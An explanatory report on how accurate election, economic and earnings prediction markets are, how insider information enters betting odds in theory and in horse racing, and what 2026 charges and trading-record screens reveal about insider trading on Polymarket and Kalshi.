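During the last month of the 2024 campaign, Trump's price averaged 2.4 percentage points higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi. Part of the gap may have come from one French trader, known publicly as Théo, who used several accounts to bet more than $30 million on Trump. Sethi suggested that somebody was probably manipulating the price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

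Théo told The Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned his own polls. He had the pollster ask people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he suspected that some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their own preference. He didn't release the results, but a private poll isn't inside information, so he counts as an analyst.

A model that used only published polls couldn't include the results of Théo's polls, but its builders could have asked voters the same question. Théo would have won the same bet even if his polls had been worthless, so his profit doesn't prove that they were good. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the gap between the two exchanges his bets explain.

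### Adjusted polls against the Iowa market

The Iowa Electronic Markets had a good reputation in the early 2000s because their prices were usually closer to the election result than the latest poll. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) argued in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* that this was the wrong comparison. A poll in May measures how people would vote in May, while a price is a forecast for November. Early leads usually shrink, and anyone who knows that can make a better forecast from the same poll.

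They used polls and results from 1952 onward to estimate how much of a lead survives. For each of the 200 days before an election, they fitted the equation

V = α + βP

where P is the incumbent party's share in the polls minus 50, and V is its final share minus 50. The slope β rose from below 0.4 early in the campaign to about 0.8 at the end. With a slope of 0.4, and leaving α aside, a 60–40 lead becomes a forecast of 54–46. They estimated the numbers for each election only from earlier elections, so the forecasts used nothing that a trader at the time couldn't have known.

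In one of Iowa's two kinds of presidential market, a contract paid in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote. Over the five elections from 1988 to 2004, the contract prices missed the final share by 2.41 points on average. Unadjusted polls missed by 4.46 points, but adjusted polls missed by only 2.13, and a seven-day average of the adjusted polls missed by about 1.7.

The other market paid $1 if a candidate won the popular vote. To compare it with the polls, Erikson and Wlezien calculated how likely the incumbent party was to finish above 50%, given the usual size of forecast errors. If that error is 4 points, for example, a forecast of 54% implies about an 84% chance of winning. On 87% of days over four elections, their probabilities were closer to the outcome than the market price was. Buying one contract a day on whichever candidate was priced below their estimate would have returned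 15%.

The 87% figure overstates the model's advantage because Erikson and Wlezien compared absolute errors, a measure that favours exaggerated forecasts. A forecaster who believes a candidate has a 70% chance has an expected absolute error of 0.42 when reporting 70%, but only 0.30 when reporting 100%. The model was usually more confident than the market, and the candidates it favoured usually won. Four elections are too few to tell whether this was good judgment or luck. The 15% return depends on the same four outcomes.

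Their evidence on vote shares is more convincing, because a predicted share can be too high or too low whoever wins. To answer the objection that they had adjusted the polls but not the prices, they also corrected the vote-share prices using the market's record in the other elections. The adjusted polls still beat the corrected prices in four of the five elections and on 64% of days.

They also tested whether the Iowa price added information to the polls. They imagined a bookmaker who used their vote forecast as the line and took bets on whether the result would be higher or lower. Someone who always bet in the direction of the Iowa price would have won 58% of the time against a line based on the latest polls, but only 52% against one based on a week of polls. Much of the market's apparent extra information therefore came from ignoring the occasional odd poll, which a model can do by averaging.

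The Iowa market limited each trader to $500, and Erikson and Wlezien acknowledged that some readers would dismiss it as a toy market. PredictIt's 2024 result suggests that such limits may matter. The two studies don't contradict each other, because adjusted polls could beat a small, capped market and still fail to beat Polymarket.

A later paper, *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012), found that betting prices predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polls existed than afterwards. According to Crane and Strumpf, New York's betting markets picked the winner in all but one of the elections from 1884 to 1940. Bettors in 1900 had to find out for themselves how people meant to vote, and everybody else could learn it from their prices. Once newspapers began printing polls, much of that knowledge was public.

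### Calibration by subject and time

Erikson and Wlezien found that Iowa prices stayed too close to 50%, and modern political markets have the same fault. Le measured it on Kalshi with a slope b, which converts the odds implied by a price into the odds at which contracts actually paid out:

actual odds = (price odds)^b

A 70-cent contract has price odds of 7 to 3. If b is 1, it pays out 70% of the time. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if b is below 1, they are too extreme. The table uses Le's slopes to show how often a 70-cent contract would pay out. It leaves out a second term in Le's equation, which allows for a general tilt toward Yes or No.

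| Time before the market closes | Politics | Sports | Finance | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 76% | 72% | 69% | 64% |
| 1 to 2 days | 78% | 71% | 67% | 69% |
| 2 days to a week | 83% | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Over a month | 81% | 81% | 73% | 76% |

Prices in most subjects are too close to 50% a month ahead. Political prices stay that way until the end, while weather prices become too extreme in the final hours. A forecaster who learned from political markets to push every price away from 50% would therefore make last-minute weather forecasts worse.

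The political pattern also appears on Polymarket, which makes it more credible. But many political contracts depend on the same few elections, and Le estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise, so treating 83% as a precise correction for the next 70-cent contract would be risky. In 2024, the models' national forecasts were closer to 50% than the prices, so they didn't correct for this weakness.

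### Inflation, interest rates and company earnings

Economic data come out every month, which gives researchers more outcomes to work with than elections do. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared Kalshi with surveys of professional forecasters and with interest-rate futures. It didn't test econometric models, so it can't show whether a good one would beat the market.

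Kalshi lists contracts on whether a number will exceed various thresholds. If "above 4.00%" costs 40 cents and "above 4.25%" costs 22 cents, the difference implies an 18% chance that the number will fall between them. Diercks and colleagues used these differences to build a probability distribution, and took its mean, median and most likely value as forecasts.

On the day of the data release, Kalshi's median forecast for headline consumer price inflation missed by 0.063 percentage points on average, compared with 0.081 for the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The two were about equally accurate for unemployment and for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons with the Bloomberg consensus. Kalshi was more accurate at the 10% significance level in three of them, all for headline inflation, and Bloomberg in none. Chance alone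 would produce about two significant results in 18, so this is weak evidence that Kalshi is better, though stronger evidence that it is about as good. Kalshi's prices are also available weeks before the Bloomberg survey.

Kalshi's median and most likely forecasts were right on the day before every Federal Reserve meeting in the sample, which began in 2022. An AI forecaster, or anyone else, could have matched that record by copying Kalshi's prices. Futures did slightly worse, mainly because of September 2024, when Kalshi traders thought a half-point cut was more likely than a quarter-point one and were right.

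The results for company earnings sound more impressive. Polymarket lists contracts on whether a company will report higher earnings per share than analysts expect. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports that these markets were right 78% of the time a day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. An earlier version of the research, *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025), put the markets' figure at 77%, based on 294 announcements from a single earnings season, September to November 2025.

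In that season, 74% of the companies beat the analysts' estimate. Always predicting "beat" would have been right almost as often as the market a day ahead, and more often than the market a week ahead (68%). The analysts' 62% is an indirect measure, because nobody asked them whether a company would beat their own estimate. The researchers instead counted a rise in the average estimate after the market opened as a prediction of "beat" and a fall as a prediction of "miss", which they could do for only 171 announcements.

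The prices did contain useful information, which the accuracy figures mostly don't show. About 61% of the companies priced below 50 cents the day before missed the estimate, compared with 26% of all companies. Prediction market prices also added information to analysts' estimates in explaining how share prices reacted to the announcements. The estimates alone accounted for 3.6% of the variation in returns, and adding the market price raised this to 5.8%.

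Some of that information may have come from insiders. JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street* reports that researchers at London Business School and Yale found these markets more accurate for companies audited by one accounting firm, which the researchers declined to name. Auditors see a company's figures before the public does, so a leak could explain this, but that firm's clients may also be easier to predict.

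## How does inside information get into betting odds, and how much did racing odds contain?

Inside information gets into a betting price when insiders bet. The people taking the bets see only the money, so they have to judge how likely it is to come from someone who knows more than they do. Economists have worked out how far the price should move in response.

Economists have also used horse racing to estimate the share of bets that come from insiders. The best-known estimate is about 2%, but the method behind it mostly measures the bookmaker's margin. Odds movements before a race are better evidence. They show that late bets contain information, but not whether those bets came from insiders or from analysts.

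### How a market maker learns from trades

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, studied a market maker, someone who always offers to buy at one price (the bid) and sell at a slightly higher one (the ask). They assumed that the market maker has no costs and that competition removes any profit. The two prices must still differ, because the people who accept an offer are more likely than average to know that it is a bad one for the market maker. Economists call this problem adverse selection. To break even, the market maker has to recover from uninformed traders what it loses to informed ones.

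Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the market maker thinks the chance is 10%. One trader in five knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. This is a simple case of the version that *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) describes, in which a fixed fraction of traders is informed. If the event is going to happen, the next trader will buy with a probability of 60%, made up of the 20% who know and half of the other 80%. If it isn't, the probability is 40%. After a purchase, the chance of the event is therefore

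(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 14.3%

The same calculation for a sale gives 6.9%. The market maker asks 14.3 cents and bids 6.9 cents, so each price already allows for what the trade would reveal.

Whoever quotes these prices breaks even exactly. Over 1,000 contracts like this one, the first trader is an informed buyer about 20 times and makes 85.7 cents each time, or $17 in total. About 400 times it is an uninformed buyer, who pays 4.3 cents more than the contract is worth on average, which also comes to $17.

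Each further purchase multiplies the odds of the event by 1.5, so three in a row raise the estimate from 10% to only 27%. The rise is this small, even though a fifth of the traders know the answer, because three purchases in a row happen 6.4% of the time when the event isn't coming, and the market maker started out thinking that case nine times as likely. If the event is coming, the estimate takes about 55 trades on average to pass 90%.

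With fewer informed traders, the price adjusts much more slowly, so a market can have insiders and still have an inaccurate price. If only one trader in 50 knows that the event will happen, the estimate after 1,000 trades will typically be about 20%. About a quarter of the time it will still be below the original 10%, because random sales will have outnumbered all the purchases.

Glosten and Milgrom proved that the market maker's estimate and the informed traders' estimates converge if there is enough trade. They called the informed traders "insiders" but noted that these might be people who are good at using public information. The market maker doesn't need to know which kind they are, because the right response to a purchase is the same either way.

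In the example, the uninformed traders accept any price, but real ones stop trading if the spread is too wide. Glosten and Milgrom showed that too many informed traders can therefore shut the market down. No more inside information then reaches the price, because insiders reveal what they know only by trading. The market stays shut until the insiders leave or some of their information comes out another way.

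Bookmakers have an advantage over this imaginary market maker because they know who is betting. Whelan (2024) explains in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* that they accept only small bets while their odds are new and use those bets to correct the odds. Pinnacle and similar bookmakers let successful customers keep betting, but move their odds more when those customers bet. An insider with a long winning record therefore reveals more information with each bet than a stranger does.

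### Why the price lags behind what insiders know

Glosten and Milgrom's traders buy one contract at a time. Another 1985 paper, Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, explains why an insider who can choose how much to buy, and when, has good reason to buy slowly.

In a simplified version of the argument, a contract costs 10 cents, its price rises by one cent for every 100 contracts bought, and an insider knows that it will pay $1. If the insider places a single order and pays the final price for every contract, the most profitable order is 4,500 contracts, which raises the price to 55 cents and earns $2,025. A larger order would earn less because it would raise the price of every contract. If the insider instead splits the purchase into many small orders, each one goes through at the price reached so far. The insider can then profit by buying until the price is close to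 $1, which takes about 9,000 contracts at an average of 55 cents and earns about $4,050.

In Kyle's full model, gradual trading also doubles the insider's expected profit. The model also includes people who trade for unrelated reasons. Their orders hide the insider's, so the more they trade, the less the market maker should infer from any one order. The price gradually absorbs what the insider knows and reflects all of it only at the end of trading. If several insiders know the same thing, each has to trade quickly, before another takes the profit.

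Some information never reaches the price because nobody has paid to collect it. Hubáček and Šír's remark that a perfectly efficient market would not stay efficient goes back to a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose a private poll costs $50,000. Traders will commission it only if they expect to make at least that much from the gap between the price and the poll's result. If prices always reflected the result, nobody would pay for the poll, and then prices couldn't reflect it. Traders will keep paying for research only if prices are wrong often enough for them to recover the cost.

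This argument fits analysts better than insiders. A stable hand who notices at work that a horse is lame gets the information for free. The risk of losing a job, or a lack of money to bet with, is more likely to hold an insider back. A £50 bet may hardly move the odds, even if it is perfectly informed.

### Shin's bookmaker

A bookmaker can also respond to insiders before they bet by offering worse odds. Hyun Song Shin developed this idea in three papers between 1991 and 1993, and used it to explain the favourite-longshot bias. Later researchers turned the version in his 1992 paper, *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, into a measure of insider trading.

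In this model, a bookmaker knows each horse's true chance p, sets the odds, and can't change them once betting starts. A fraction z of the money comes from insiders who know the winner. The rest comes from people who are each convinced that a particular horse will win, and the share who back each horse equals its true chance.

Suppose people bet $1,000 on a race between horses with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. Insiders who know the winner bet $20 of it, and the public spreads the rest in proportion to those chances. If the favourite wins, the public holds $588 of the winning bets and insiders hold $20, or 3% of the total. If the longshot wins, the public holds $98 and insiders still hold $20, which is now 17%. Insiders therefore cost the bookmaker proportionally more on longshots, so the bookmaker shortens those odds the most.

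Shin also assumed that bookmakers compete for the right to take the bets by offering the smallest total of implied probabilities, and that competition leaves them with no expected profit. The implied probability of each horse, margin included, is then proportional to

√(z·p + (1 − z)·p²)

With no insiders, this equals p, and the odds have no longshot bias. Insiders cause the odds to overstate a longshot's probability of winning by a larger proportion than a favourite's.

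Researchers observe the odds and want to know p and z, so they have to run the formula backwards. Cain, Law and Peel showed in 1997 how to do this for a single race. If π is a horse's implied probability and β is the total for all the runners, then

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)·π²/β) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

The last step is to find the z at which the horses' chances add up to 1. In the invented race below, the implied probabilities add up to 1.041. If z were zero, the formula would give chances that add up to 1.02. Raising z lowers that total, which reaches 1 when z is 2.1%, the estimated insider share.

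| | Favourite | Second horse | Longshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal odds | 1.62 | 3.20 | 9.00 |
| Implied probability | 61.7% | 31.3% | 11.1% |
| Chance by simple rescaling | 59.3% | 30.0% | 10.7% |
| Chance by Shin's formula | 60.1% | 29.9% | 10.0% |
| Expected loss per $1 bet, by Shin's formula | 2.7 cents | 4.3 cents | 10.0 cents |

People still use the formula to turn odds into probabilities, and Goto describes two current versions. In the first, insiders bet only on the eventual winner, and a computer solves the formula by trial and error. In the second, insiders may bet on several outcomes, and the formula has an exact solution. Either version may give better probabilities than simple rescaling, even if insiders have nothing to do with the longshot bias, because it takes more of the bookmaker's margin off the longshots.

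### The 2% estimate

For a small insider share, Shin's formula reduces to a very simple approximation, in which n is the number of runners:

margin ≈ z × (n − 1)

Each extra runner should add about z, the insider share, to the bookmaker's margin. If races with 15 runners have margins 20 percentage points higher than races with five, the estimated insider share is 2%.

Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, used the link between margins and the number of runners to estimate z. Coleman (2007), in *Just How Serious Is Insider Trading?*, reports that Shin used data from 136 British races in 1991 and estimated that insiders placed about 2% of bets. Coleman also summarizes later estimates from similar methods, including about 4% for Irish racing and 1.9% to 7.8% across eight sports. Coleman's own estimate for bookmakers' odds in Melbourne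 from 1996 to 2004 was 2.2%.

Vaughan Williams and Paton (1997), in *Why Is There a Favourite-Longshot Bias in British Racetrack Betting Markets?*, compared top handicaps with more obscure races. In a handicap, the better horses carry more weight. The top handicaps get so much press coverage that stables have little private information left to bet on. If Shin was right, the margin should rise less steeply with the number of runners in these races than in obscure ones.

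They tested this on more than 5,000 horses from the 1992 flat season. Coleman reports that they estimated insider trading at 2.1% of bets in lower-grade races and about a third of that in the top handicaps. Rodgers (1997), in *A little inside information is worth pounds 85m a year in racing*, reported that they could not identify any insider trading in the top handicaps. The two accounts agree if the smaller estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The £85 million in Rodgers's headline is 2% of everything people bet on British racing in a year.

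This is stronger evidence than a single average, because Vaughan Williams and Paton predicted where the effect should be weak and then found it weak there. But apart from any difference in secrecy, the top handicaps also attract much more money than minor races, so bookmakers may compete harder for it and have less need to protect themselves against their own mistakes on each horse. Coleman's Melbourne results also point the other way, since the estimated insider shares were highest in races with small fields and large prizes.

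### Does Shin's measure count insiders?

Shin's method attributes the whole margin to insiders, because the bookmaker in the model has no costs and makes no profit. Real bookmakers need a margin to pay for staff, advertising and research. Whelan notes that Flutter, the owner of Paddy Power, kept 11.8% of the money bet with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2023. If a bookmaker offers 1.90 on both sides of an even contest, the margin is 5.3%, and the formula gives an insider share that is also 5.3%, even if no insider bet on the match.

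Whelan calculated the measure for 84,230 European football matches and about 56,000 professional tennis matches. Its correlation with the margin was 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis. The approximation above explains these high correlations, and the table compares it with the published estimates.

| Market | Average margin | Outcomes | Margin ÷ (outcomes − 1) | Published insider share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
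| Tennis, 2011–2022 | 5.8% | 2 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Football, 2011–2022 | 6.9% | 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Melbourne bookmakers, 1996–2004 | 20.4% | 11 on average | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The margin and the number of outcomes alone predict the insider shares almost perfectly. The tennis figure is higher than the football one mainly because a tennis match can't end in a draw. The same arithmetic may explain Coleman's result for small fields, because the formula divides the margin among fewer runners.

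A test on the Melbourne betting pool, known as the Tote, is even stronger evidence against Shin's measure. Nobody sets the odds in a pool, so nobody can shorten them to protect against insiders, and the measure should be zero. An abstract reprinted in Schnytzer (2007), in *The Inside Track*, describes a study of 1,796 races that found a value of just over 2% for the pool, almost the same as for the bookmakers. This was reported as a surprise, but Coleman puts the pool's take at 16.9%, a margin of 20.3%, which is nearly identical to the bookmakers'. With that margin and about 11 runners in each race, Shin's formula had to give about 2%.

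The estimates are also implausible for major sports. A bettor who picked every result correctly in Whelan's football data would have made a profit of 176% per bet. Whelan reports that one of the best-known professional betting firms aims for profits of 1% to 3%, so it is hard to believe that such bettors place 3.5% of all the money. The measure can also describe a larger group who know the result only some of the time, but even bettors who knew the result of one match in ten and guessed the rest would have made about 11% per bet.

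This objection applies less to Shin's own regression than to the single-race formula, because a fixed charge for costs wouldn't rise with the number of runners. But margins could rise with the number of runners for other reasons. For example, if bettors overrate longshots, a bookmaker can add a percentage point or two to the implied probability of every outsider, so a race with more outsiders will have a higher margin.

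That possibility matters because the longshot bias has several explanations that don't involve insiders. Vaughan Williams and Sung found the same bias in online poker, where honest players have no inside information about the next card. They concluded that misjudged probabilities explained it better than a taste for risk. The bias was also strong in the Melbourne pool. In Coleman's data for 2000 to 2004, bets on horses paying $40 or more lost 43% of the money staked, compared with 12% for horses paying $5 or less.

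A bookmaker may also create the bias because customers disagree about each team's chances. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (Whelan, 2023) gives an example in which one team has a 70% chance of winning and customers' estimates of that chance range evenly from 60% to 80%. At fair odds, half of them would back each team. If the bookmaker cuts both sets of odds by 10%, only 11% of customers still back the favourite, but 33% still back the longshot. Longshot bettors are less put off by bad odds, so a bookmaker seeking profit gives them worse ones.

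Whelan also re-examined Shin's first model, from 1991, which many economists cite as proof that insiders cause the bias. In that model, bettors pay attention to the odds, and insiders don't affect the bias because they lower the odds on both teams by the same proportion. When bettors' beliefs are more realistic, insiders have a tiny effect. For a favourite with a 60% chance of winning, raising the insider share from zero to 10% changes the ratio of the favourite's odds to the longshot's only from 0.682 to 0.685.

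Whelan also sees the same model as a reason to doubt that insiders are common, which seems too strong a conclusion. When customers' beliefs are within six percentage points of the truth, an insider share of 5% makes betting unprofitable for the bookmaker unless the favourite has more than an 85% chance of winning. But the bookmaker in the model can't change the odds after a suspicious bet, refuse it or ban the customer. Real bookmakers do all of these things, and the result may only show why they need to.

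None of this rules out Shin's mechanism. Vaughan Williams and Paton concluded that fear of insiders could explain at least some of the bias in British racing, alongside the habits of ordinary bettors. But one set of odds isn't enough to distinguish a charge for insiders from any other charge. Glosten and Milgrom showed that a series of prices can help, which is a reason to look at how odds move. When a spread only covers costs, trade prices bounce between the bid and the ask, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. If the spread reflects informed trading, a purchase raises the dealer's estimate of the asset's value, and the price tends to stay up.

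### Odds that shorten before the start

In 1976 Jack Dowie compared the odds forecast the day before a race with the starting price, the odds when the race begins. He used the 1973 British flat season and concluded that insider trading was not significant. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts took a more sophisticated approach and concluded that it was significant.

According to Whelan's summary of the paper, Crafts identified stable staff as likely insiders. Many were badly paid and bet to top up their wages. They had the biggest advantage with horses that had never raced or were returning from injury, because the public knew little about them.

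The data covered every race in Britain from September 11, 1982 to January 8, 1983. Property Chronicle reports that 2,280 of the 16,769 runners, or 13.6%, showed a "marked" difference between the morning forecast and the starting price. Crafts defined this as a change in implied probability by a factor of more than 1.5, such as a rise from 10% to over 15%. Crafts (2008), in *Winning Systems?*, recalled that the results showed considerable potential for profitable insider trading. But people who waited and bet at the starting price couldn't share the profits, as one would expect if the insiders' bets had already moved the odds.

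The 13.6% is not a count of insider bets, because the odds could also move a long way from the morning forecast when it had rained, when a rival had dropped out, or when the journalist who made the forecast was wrong. In some of the marked moves, the odds got longer. That would happen to horses that their stables didn't expect to win, but also to horses that the newspapers had overrated.

Coleman looked at the last recorded change in bookmakers' odds before 3,540 Melbourne races. The odds shortened in that change for 28% of all runners but for 44% of winners. In the pool, the figures were 37% and 46%, based on 799 races. These differences are too large to be luck, and Coleman took them as strong evidence that insiders bet late. But favourites could account for part of the differences. They win more often than other horses, so if their odds also tend to shorten more often near the start, winners'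 odds will too, even if late bettors have no inside information.

To deal with this problem, a study has to compare horses that started with the same odds. Schnytzer, Lamers and Makropoulou (2009), in *The Impact of Insider Trading on Forecasting*, made this comparison for 45,296 horses in 4,017 Australian races from the 1997–98 season. They studied what Australians call a plunge, in which an insider sends several people to back a horse with different bookmakers at the same moment, and the odds suddenly drop. The insider spreads the bets because each bookmaker can refuse a very large one.

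They first predicted winners from the opening odds, which bookmakers post about half an hour before the race, and then added the size of any plunge. Horses whose odds shortened won significantly more often than their opening odds implied. But adding plunges improved the predictions only slightly, raising a standard measure of the model's fit from 0.139 to 0.146, where 1 is perfect. Betting a dollar at the starting price on the model's favourite in every race lost 10.2% using opening odds alone and 7.1% using the best version that included plunges. As in Crafts's study, the moves contained information, but an outsider who saw them couldn't profit by betting afterwards.

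Schnytzer had already studied Melbourne betting with Yuval Shilony in a 1995 paper, *Inside Information in a Betting Market*, which compared parallel betting markets to see whether some bettors had information that others lacked. The later paper cites this work as showing that plunges contain inside information, while Coleman describes the evidence as generally weak and says Schnytzer and Shilony concluded that insider trading was declining. The setting was unusual because insiders could legally bet with Melbourne's bookmakers, as Schnytzer and Shilony point out in *Insider trading and bias in a market for state-contingent claims*.

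That is partly why Schnytzer rejected Shin's 2% estimate in the 2007 post. Schnytzer argued that if insiders place so few bets even where the law allows it, insider trading is too trivial to matter, which seemed absurd to someone who knew the racetrack. Schnytzer and colleagues estimated 26% to 33% for Australian racing, more than ten times Coleman's estimate for Melbourne.

Their method treats a bookmaker's opening odds as an option, a right to buy at a fixed price, which is valuable to an insider if the horse's true chance is higher than the odds imply. The more the odds move before the race, the more that right is worth. But they assumed that opening odds contain most of the public information, so their method attributes later movements to insiders. It would count a skilled analyst who waited until the last few minutes to bet as an insider, along with people who copied someone else's bet.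 The researchers suspected that bettors were following the crowd on late plunges. They counted any fall in a horse's odds as a plunge, and 31% of runners met that definition.

Shin's method can produce a positive estimate of insider betting when there is none, and this one can count analysts and imitators as insiders. The true share of insider bets could be close to either estimate or between them. Even knowing the true share wouldn't show how much insiders contribute to the accuracy of the price, because that also depends on how much they know and how much other people trade.

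*Information in Speculative Markets* approaches that question more directly, by studying a rule change in horse-race betting that affected only a select few traders. It concludes that most of the information had come from the majority of traders, not those few. The finding held for different types of race and different measures of forecasting accuracy. The paper doesn't separate insiders from analysts either, but its finding counts against the idea that racing odds are accurate mostly because of a handful of people. Much of the extra information in the odds that Benter combined with his model probably came from thousands of people who watched the horses closely, and a smaller amount from those who worked in the stables.

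## How common is insider trading on Polymarket and Kalshi?

Nobody has a reliable estimate. By early December 2026, prosecutors in the United States and Israel had charged at least four people with using secret information to bet, and Kalshi had punished several users for breaking its rules. Researchers who searched Polymarket's trading records flagged far more suspicious bets, over 200,000 in the best-known study. But their methods also flag people who were skilful or lucky, so we can't tell from these totals how many insiders there were. The evidence is strongest for markets on military action, which had attracted about 3.5% of the money bet on Polymarket by March 2026.

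### Charges and sanctions

The best-documented case involves the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, a soldier named Gannon Ken Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the raid. Prosecutors say he opened a Polymarket account around December 26 and bet about $33,034 on outcomes such as Maduro being out of power by the end of January. He made a profit of about $409,881. He must have paid an average of 7.5 cents or less per contract, so the prices implied a low chance of these events when he bought. According to the indictment, he asked Polymarket to delete the account on January 6, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

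This was the first time that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of prediction markets, had brought insider-trading charges over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. In August his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the alleged bets weren't a crime, Bloomberg reported (Van Voris, 2026). They later argued that prosecutors couldn't link the alleged crimes to New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). The trial was due to begin on December 7. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that it would also have to settle whether the contracts were swaps, a type of derivative that the CFTC regulates.

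In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million on Polymarket from inside information about what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

*From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by the law professors Mitts and Ofir, reports that Israeli authorities indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket. Sethi's *Trading on Violence* links the charges to bets made ahead of strikes on Iran. One of the accused may have traded as "ricosuave666", an account that made roughly $155,000 when Israel struck Iran on June 13, 2025. Mitts and Ofir found that this profit closely matched the sum in the charges, according to Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026).

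Kalshi announced early in 2026 that it was seeking fines from two users. One of them, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, had bet on which words people would say in unreleased shows. In April Kalshi banned and fined a handful of political candidates for betting on themselves, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

The exchanges have investigated many more cases than they have punished. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that total in the first three months of 2026. Polymarket had looked into "dozens" of bets on the midterms by late October and, according to an NPR source, had referred at least two cases to the CFTC. An investigation may find nothing, and the number of investigations would rise with more trading or more investigators even if insider trading were no more common.

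Some insiders also get past the checks. Kalshi said in July that it had blocked dozens of campaign staff from betting on elections, but one staffer told NPR they had got around the block and shared records of the trades. NPR had reported in May that campaign workers made "thousands" by using private polls to bet on their own candidates. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts said that Van Dyke was easy to trace because he used a personal email address, but that most informed trading is very difficult or impossible to detect. Polymarket's head of investigations, Shana Bautista, was more optimistic, telling NPR that her team had always been able to identify "potentially" who the traders were.

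Even a full list of offences could leave out people who traded on inside information and include people who didn't. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that US commodity law generally forbids trading on non-public information only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Someone with inside information but no such duty might therefore trade legally. The exchanges' rules forbid more than the law does, and a candidate who bets on winning can break them while knowing no more about the voters than the polls show.

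### Five signals in the trading records

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under a wallet address rather than a person's name, and anyone can search those records for suspicious patterns. Kalshi also publishes its trades but doesn't show which account made them, so outsiders can't easily follow one customer's bets. The large-scale searches for suspicious trades therefore cover only Polymarket.

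Mitts and Ofir searched all of Polymarket's markets from February 2024 to February 2026, more than 93,000 in total. They gave a score to each pair of one wallet and one market, based on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- how much profit it made
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet on one side.

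They scored pairs rather than whole wallets because an insider may have inside information about only one event. A soldier who won money betting on a secret raid and then lost money on football might look ordinary overall, but the bets on the raid would still stand out.

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than Mitts and Ofir considered normal. They say the $143 million is almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen excluded sales and positions under $500 and couldn't detect insiders who kept their bets small to avoid attention.

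The average profit was about $680 per flagged pair, so most of the pairs can't have resembled the Maduro bets. The data contained nearly 50,000 wallets, with an average of more than four flagged markets each. An insider might buy several related contracts, as Van Dyke allegedly did, but that average would also fit traders who habitually make large, one-sided bets.

Someone who buys contracts at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time, so a win rate of 69.9% isn't remarkable in itself. To see what chance would produce, Mitts and Ofir ran a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times and recalculates the win rate each time. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the shuffled ones, mainly because the sample is so large. If the 210,718 bets were independent, one standard deviation would be about 0.1 percentage points, so a gap of 60 standard deviations would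 be only about six points.

### How a screen can flag luck and skill

Profit is one of the five signals, so the screen is more likely to flag a bet if it won. The flagged bets can therefore have a high win rate even if none of the bettors had inside information.

Suppose 1,000 people each bet $1,000 at even odds on a different coin toss. About 500 win $1,000 each, and the rest lose their stakes. A screen that treats profit as suspicious might flag 350 of the winners and 150 of the losers. The flagged bets have a win rate of 70% and a combined profit of $200,000, all of it due to luck. The 500 people it didn't flag lost a combined $200,000.

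A permutation test can correct for this if the researchers shuffle the outcomes and rerun the whole screen, including the profit signal, on each shuffled set, because luck will then raise the win rate in the shuffled data too. Comparing the flagged bets with randomly chosen bets would not correct for it. Even the first version would only rule out luck, since a good analyst's bets would pass it as easily as an insider's.

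Harry Crane, a statistics professor at Rutgers, made the same objection when Business Insider reported the study in March 2026. He said a winning bet received "disproportionately more weight than a losing bet of the exact same type", and that profit affected the ranking more than the things ordinary people would find suspicious.

The highest-ranked trades support this criticism. Most of the top 20 were on the results of the 2024 US election, which depended on the votes of more than 150 million people. Someone could have had inside information about private campaign polls, but nobody could have known the result. A trader like Théo, who made large bets on Trump after paying for private polls, would match several of the signals despite being an analyst rather than an insider.

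Mitts accepts much of this. He told Business Insider that he and Ofir usually wrote "informed" rather than "insider" trading because of markets like the election. According to the study, they kept the election bets in to avoid accusations of adjusting the method to get a particular answer. In the Columbia interview, he counted traders' own state and county election models as non-public information, since the rest of the world didn't have them. That is a reasonable definition of informed trading, but it means the $143 million includes money people earned by building better models, so it can't be a lower bound on insiders' profits.

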